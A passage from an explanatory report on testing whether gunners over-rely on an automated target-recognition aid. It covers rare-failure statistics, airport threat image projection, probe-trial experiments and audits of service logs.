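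Some checks are therefore worth making for the information they provide, even when the contact alone wouldn't justify them. Suppose the share of wrong labels in some category jumps from 1 percent to 10 percent, and a check catches a wrong label four times in five. A gunner who checks every label will find the first error after about 12 labels on average. One who checks every tenth label will need about 125, and one who has stopped checking will find an error only by accident.

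## Testing reliance at realistic failure rates

A unit could test its gunners at the failure rate they meet in service to learn whether they still catch the aid's errors there, but a session at that rate contains too few errors to score. Airport security has a similar problem because screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports insert fake ones into real work.

### How many failures a test needs

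If the aid is wrong on 1 percent of contacts, the chance of no errors in 100 contacts is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. In a unit of 30 gunners who each judge 100 contacts, about 11 would encounter no errors, 11 would encounter one, and 8 would encounter two or more. An instructor would learn nothing about how the first group handles errors, and very little about the others.

A gunner who catches all n of the aid's errors in a test could still have a miss rate of up to about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. If a gunner misses a share m of the errors, the chance of catching n in a row is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for m gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for estimating the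 risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

To show that one gunner misses no more than 10 percent of the aid's errors, an instructor needs about 30 errors. If the aid fails on 1 percent of contacts, that takes 3,000 contacts, or almost 17 hours in the simulator at 20 seconds each. The gunner must also catch all 30 errors. A gunner whose true miss rate is 5 percent, and who should therefore pass, would do so only about one time in five. Allowing one miss makes the test fairer but raises the requirement to 46 errors, or 4,600 contacts.

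Unmarked targets are even rarer. In the earlier example with 5 percent target prevalence, the aid fails to mark 5 targets per 1,000 contacts, so getting 30 unmarked targets would take 6,000 contacts. The improved aid leaves only one target unmarked per 1,000 contacts, so getting 30 would take 30,000.

Shorter tests give less precise estimates. A gunner who catches 8 of the aid's 10 errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, so the test can't distinguish someone who misses half of the errors from someone who misses hardly any.

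### Raising the failure rate and reweighting

The usual shortcut is to make the aid fail much more often in the test and then adjust the results to the service rate. With q as the aid failure rate in service, m the over-reliance rate measured in the session and r the under-reliance rate, the expected share of contacts on which the gunner makes a reliance error in service is

q × m + (1 − q) × r

Suppose the aid mislabels 40 of 200 contacts in a test. A gunner accepts 8 of the 40 wrong labels (20 percent) and rejects 8 of the 160 right ones (5 percent). The first column of results below applies these rates to 1,000 service contacts, 10 of them mislabeled. The second column assumes that the gunner becomes less suspicious in service, accepting half of the wrong labels and rejecting only 1 percent of the right ones.

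| Per 1,000 service contacts | Reweighted from the test | If the gunner relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted, of 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Right labels rejected, of 990 | about 50 | about 10 |
| All reliance errors | about 52 | about 15 |

The reweighted figures understate over-reliance by more than half and greatly overstate under-reliance. They would be correct only if m and r were the same in the test and in service, so that the chance of catching a failure did not depend on how often failures occur. The radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic than in a target-rich session, which is evidence against that assumption, at least for rare targets.

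The mix of failures in a test also has to match the mix in service. If half the failures in a test are unmarked targets and half are false "hostile" labels, a gunner who misses 60 percent of the unmarked targets and accepts 20 percent of the false labels misses 40 percent of the aid's errors overall. In the example at 5 percent prevalence, 95 of every 100 aid errors are false "hostile" labels, so the same gunner would miss 22 percent in service. An instructor can correct for a mismatched mix by reweighting the gunner's rate for each kind of error, but no calculation on the test results can correct for a change in the gunner's behavior.

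A test at a high failure rate is still useful for ranking people. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students search for a T among similar shapes, once with a target on half of the trials and once with a target on 10 percent, with 27 targets each time. The students found 58 percent of the targets when they were common and 40 percent when they were rare. Their scores in the two conditions, measured as hits minus false alarms, correlated at 0.67.

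Students who did well with common targets tended to do well with rare ones, but a student's score in one condition was a poor guide to the exact score in the other. Based on the reported averages and standard errors, a prediction of one student's low-prevalence score from their high-prevalence score would typically be off by about 16 percentage points, even after allowing for the average drop. Some of this is noise, since 27 targets are too few to measure either score precisely. Peltier and Becker recommend the high-prevalence task as a quick way to select people for jobs with rare targets, because testing at the 0.3 percent prevalence of cancer screening would take several thousand trials per person. That is reasonable for deciding whom to hire, but it would not support certifying that a gunner misses fewer than 10 percent of the aid's errors in service.

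### Designs that keep failures rare

There are three main alternatives to the shortcut, and they differ mostly in whether the result describes a person or a group.

| Design | What it can estimate | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One late failure per gunner | The share of a group that misses a failure after a long run of correct advice | Any single gunner's miss rate |
| Several failure rates, extrapolated | How fast misses rise as failures become rarer | Whether the trend continues below the lowest rate tested |
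| Hierarchical model | The group's average, its spread, and a rough figure for each gunner | Whether a particular gunner meets a standard, if each met few failures |

In the single-late-failure design, each gunner sees perhaps 90 correctly labeled contacts and then one wrong label. If 30 of 100 gunners accept the wrong label, the group's acceptance rate is probably between 21 and 40 percent. This design measures what matters most, how people respond to an error after a long quiet spell. However, each gunner can be tested only once, because a gunner who has noticed one failure is more careful afterwards. The instructor should also vary the position of the failure and use several different ones. Otherwise gunners will tell each other what to expect, and the result will apply only to one mislabeled object, such as a tractor. Some sessions should contain no failure, since more than a third would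 have none if errors fell at random.

The same design can test whether the reweighting shortcut is valid. One group sees a wrong label after 90 correct ones, and another sees the same contact and label in a session where a fifth of the labels are wrong. If about the same share of each group accepts the label, reweighting is defensible for that aid. Detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 20 and 40 percent would take about 80 gunners per group. The closest existing evidence is the life-support experiment with 88 students, where 20 correct diagnoses before an error did no more harm than 5, but 20 is a very short run without errors.

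Testing at several higher error rates takes fewer contacts than testing at the service rate. Collecting thirty errors at each of 20, 10 and 5 percent takes 1,050 contacts, compared with 3,000 for thirty errors at a service rate of 1 percent. The instructor then fits a line to the results and extends it to the service rate. A search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues suggests this extrapolation can work. People missed 7, 16 and 30 percent of targets at prevalences of 50, 10 and 1 percent. A straight line through the first two results, plotted against the logarithm of prevalence, predicts that people would miss about 29 percent at the lowest prevalence. Reweighting the result from the 50 percent condition would have predicted 7 percent.

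The same line predicts a miss rate of about 42 percent at a prevalence of 0.1 percent, but no result exists to check this, and a straight line must fail eventually because misses cannot exceed 100 percent. The slope also varies between tasks. The miss rate of Peltier and Becker's students rose 18 percentage points when prevalence fell from 50 to 10 percent, twice the rise in Wolfe's experiment. An instructor would therefore have to measure the slope with the unit's own aid and images. Both experiments varied how often targets appeared, and it is an open question whether misses rise in the same way as an aid's errors become rare. Gunners tested at the high failure rate first may also stay suspicious at the low one, so different gunners should be tested at each rate, and the result again describes the group.

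A hierarchical model assumes that each gunner has a personal miss rate drawn from a distribution for the whole group, and estimates both together. The fewer aid failures a gunner has met, the closer the model pulls that gunner's estimate toward the group average. Suppose gunners catch 70 percent of errors on average, and the spread among them is such that the group average counts as much as ten observed errors for each gunner. The model then estimates that a gunner who catches 5 of 5 has a catch rate of (7 + 5) / (10 + 5), or 80 percent, and that one who catches 2 of 5 has a rate of 60 percent. These are better guesses than the raw scores of 100 and 40 percent. But two-thirds of the weight in each comes from other people's performance, and the plausible range for the gunner with the perfect score still runs from about 57 to 95 percent. Commanders could use such a model to compare two courses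 or follow a battalion over time, but using it to certify individual gunners would be hard to defend to those who failed.

### How airports insert known threats

The remaining option is to add embedded failures, which are known aid errors or known targets inserted among ordinary cases. Schwaninger and Wales, in a study of computer-based training for baggage screeners, trace the method's basic principles to discussions of radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent described in 1964. Airports routinely use a version called threat image projection, in which software pastes a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags.

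A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If not, colleagues search the bag by hand or test it for explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe another message that appears when a screener fails to report a projected item within a set time. The system records every hit and miss. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

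Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed almost 1.2 million threat image projection events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for a first impression or for comparing groups, but decisions about a person call for at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. On average, a screener needed 125 events to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9.

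These numbers follow the Spearman–Brown formula closely. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes a test almost four times as long. At this airport's insertion rate of 2.9 percent, the 481 events required correspond to about 16,600 bags. The average screener saw 345 events in half a year. The requirement grew during the study because hit rates rose toward 90 percent and the screeners became hard to tell apart. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 events, which no screener reached. Hit rates may have risen because the screeners improved or because they came to recognize the images.

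Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A projection hit rate one standard deviation higher raised a screener's odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. But screeners caught only 79 percent of the covert items, a smaller share than of the projected items. An instructor can therefore use projection scores to rank people, but should expect the scores to overstate how well everyone detects real items.

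One reason may be that some inserted images look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, asked 83 professional screeners to search images based on 600 that the system had produced at an airport. About one projected image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that passed through the solid heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Poor alignment made the item easier to find, but removing the misaligned images would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. The risk is still worth watching because learning to spot badly inserted images doesn't help screeners find real bombs.

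The airport's system also gave no usable count of false alarms. It measured only misses, so a screener who stopped every bag would have scored 100 percent.

### What inserted targets do to the searcher

Inserting targets makes them more common, which changes how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined this in four experiments in which students searched for letters. They call the inserted cases probes.

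In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among offset Ls, with a target on 10 percent of 250 ordinary trials. In another block, they did the same task with 50 extra trials that gave feedback. Some students got the extra trials in a burst in the middle of the block, with a target on half of them. For the others, the extra trials all had targets and were scattered through the block. Both versions raised the share of ordinary targets that students found, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. Students also took longer to answer "absent", about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8. The scattered trials raised the overall prevalence of targets from 10 to 25 percent (75 of 300 trials).

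The second experiment, with 160 students, tested whether the benefit extends to targets unlike the inserted ones. Students searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes showed each letter. The more often a letter appeared among the probes, the more its detection improved. When every probe showed the same letter, detection of that letter improved most, and detection of the other did not improve.

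Eye tracking in the third experiment helped explain this. Thirty-two students searched larger displays, and four-fifths of the probes showed one of the two letters. Probes raised the hit rate from 68 to 76 percent, mostly because students looked at the target more often. They looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes, but did not inspect more items before giving up. Inserting tanks as probes would then teach a gunner to look first at tank-shaped things, and a mortar team in the same treeline might get no extra attention.

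The fourth experiment tested whether the benefit came from feedback or from the presence of more targets. Of 81 students, 43 received feedback on the probes, and the other 38 received none and could not distinguish the probes from ordinary trials. Hit rates for the frequently inserted letter rose from 71 to 79 percent, while the rise for the other letter, from 67 to 70 percent, was not significant. The gain from probes did not differ detectably between the two groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common.

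They still recommend feedback, partly because students who received it found more targets overall (75 percent compared with 68). This is weak evidence, because the difference was about as large in the block without probes, where nobody received feedback, so the two groups may have differed by chance. A better reason for feedback is that without it, someone who misses an inserted target does not learn that it was there.

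The experiments tested students with letters, and false alarms were too rare to show whether probes changed the students' sensitivity or only their criterion. Probes could cause more false alarms with ambiguous images. Peltier and Becker note that bursts of common targets with feedback raised both hits and false alarms in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues.

Probes change the behavior they measure. If a unit inserts known targets as probes for one month and its gunners catch 80 percent, they will probably catch a smaller share after the probes stop. If the unit keeps inserting targets at the same rate permanently, the 80 percent figure is fair for the kinds of target it inserts, and the probes also make the crew more watchful.

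Inserting fewer cases causes less disturbance but also provides less information. In the mammogram study, each radiologist saw only about eight of the added cases, and Evans and colleagues treated the whole practice as a single observer. They suggest inserting cases routinely as an audit. At that rate, the audit could show how a department is doing, but it would take many years to learn much about any one reader.

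### What a targeting version would need

An airport can insert a fake gun into a real bag because a mistake delays a passenger by a few minutes. Inserting a fake vehicle into a gunner's live sight could draw fire onto whatever stands there, or hide a real threat behind a false one. Deliberately mislabeling a real object would be worse. Operators who knew about the practice might also wonder whether a real target was a test. Embedded failures therefore belong in exercises with safe weapons. A possible exception is the analyst who reviews recorded imagery hours later, provided the system intercepts any nomination of an inserted object before it leaves the desk. In the mammogram study, radiologists likewise read the inserted cases offline, and the system told them that a case was not real when they tried to file an abnormal report.

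Whole recorded scenes in which the aid actually made the error would be better than scenes with vehicles pasted in. Some airport systems already show complete prerecorded images of bags, which lets staff remove unrealistic images beforehand and include harmless bags to measure false alarms.

The operator should learn the correct answer immediately, after misses as well as catches. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice over repeated conversations and adjusted their reliance to the advisor's quality only when they received the correct answers. Without those answers, an AI model whose advice had always been wrong persuaded people as well as one with a perfect record. A gunner judging a label in two seconds is in a different position from someone chatting with an assistant, but both need the correct answers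 to learn. Buser and colleagues mention a side effect of disclosure, which is that screeners who are told that no projected item is present may assume the bag is safe, although the message gives no information about real threats. Designers of a targeting version should word its messages so that operators don't take "not a test" to mean "not a target".

The hardest requirement is to avoid teaching gunners to distrust good advice. If an aid is wrong on 1 percent of labels and the exercise adds errors on another 3 percent, gunners see about four times as many errors as the real aid makes. In the earlier example, where checks never overturn a correct label, checking is worthwhile when more than 2.5 percent of labels are wrong. A gunner who learned the error rate from the exercise would therefore check every label, while one who knew the real rate would act on most of them without checking.

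The errors inserted into the simulator should resemble the ones the aid makes in service, in both kind and difficulty. People think less of a tool that fails on easy cases, and *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two more studies that found this. Absurd errors, such as a cow labeled as a tank, could therefore lower trainees' trust in the aid more than its real weaknesses justify.

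Instructors can also insert difficult contacts on which the aid is right, disclose the truth about those too, and count how many the gunner rejects. They can tell gunners both the inserted rate and the real one. An experiment would have to settle whether people can keep the two apart under pressure. Becker's result is a reason for caution, since the students searched as if targets were common without being told so.

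### Auditing service logs

A unit could instead examine records from real service, which avoids disturbing operators with inserted contacts. The aid's log can hold each label, the operator's decision, the time it took and any use of the zoom or second camera. An auditor can use these to compute agreement rates, decision times and how often operators verify each kind of label, and to check whether any of these change over the months. However, the log usually doesn't record what the object actually was.

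A unit sometimes learns later what a contact was, from wreckage, another sensor or troops who reach the spot. But it is more likely to find out what it engaged than what it left alone, so the same log can fit very different over-reliance rates. Suppose the aid labels 200 contacts "hostile" and a gunner accepts 160 and rejects 40. Investigators later establish that 8 of the accepted labels were wrong, but nobody follows up the rejected ones. If 32 of the rejected labels were also wrong, the gunner accepted 8 of the aid's 40 errors, an over-reliance rate of 20 percent. If only 2 were wrong, the gunner accepted 8 of 10 errors, a rate of 80 percent, and rejected 38 correct labels.

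An audit could avoid this by drawing contacts at random from the whole log, including rejected labels and unmarked ground, and having experts identify each object from all the available evidence. The experts should not know what the operator decided or what happened afterwards. In mammography, estimates of the share of cancers that earlier readers missed range from 10 to 35 percent, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows that a later scan showed cancer.

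The rule of three also applies to audits. If 300 randomly chosen contacts include no case in which an operator accepted a wrong label, such cases probably make up less than 1 percent of all contacts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking anyone who reports zero events how thoroughly they looked. An expert's review is not very thorough if it relies only on the thermal image that misled both the aid and the gunner.

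Records also have to reach whoever analyzes them. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that some airports had not sent their threat image projection results to the national database of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for fiscal years 2009 through 2014. It blamed incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. TSA officials also said they did not systematically analyze test results for national trends, and TSA had judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programs unreliable. GAO later closed its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented. The gaps would probably be worse for an army whose vehicles spend weeks without a network connection.

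No armed force appears to have published results from inserting known errors into a targeting aid's output, or from checking a random sample of operators' decisions against the truth. Some may do either in secret. Even in civil aviation, US rules keep performance data from threat image projection from the public, as Becker and colleagues point out.

An evaluation can leave out the operator, as happened with TSA's full-body scanners, a civilian case closer to a targeting aid. Their automated target recognition software marks suspicious areas on a generic outline of the passenger, and an officer then has to find out what is there. GAO reported in 2014 that TSA had not included officers' ability to resolve these alarms when it determined how well the scanners worked overall.
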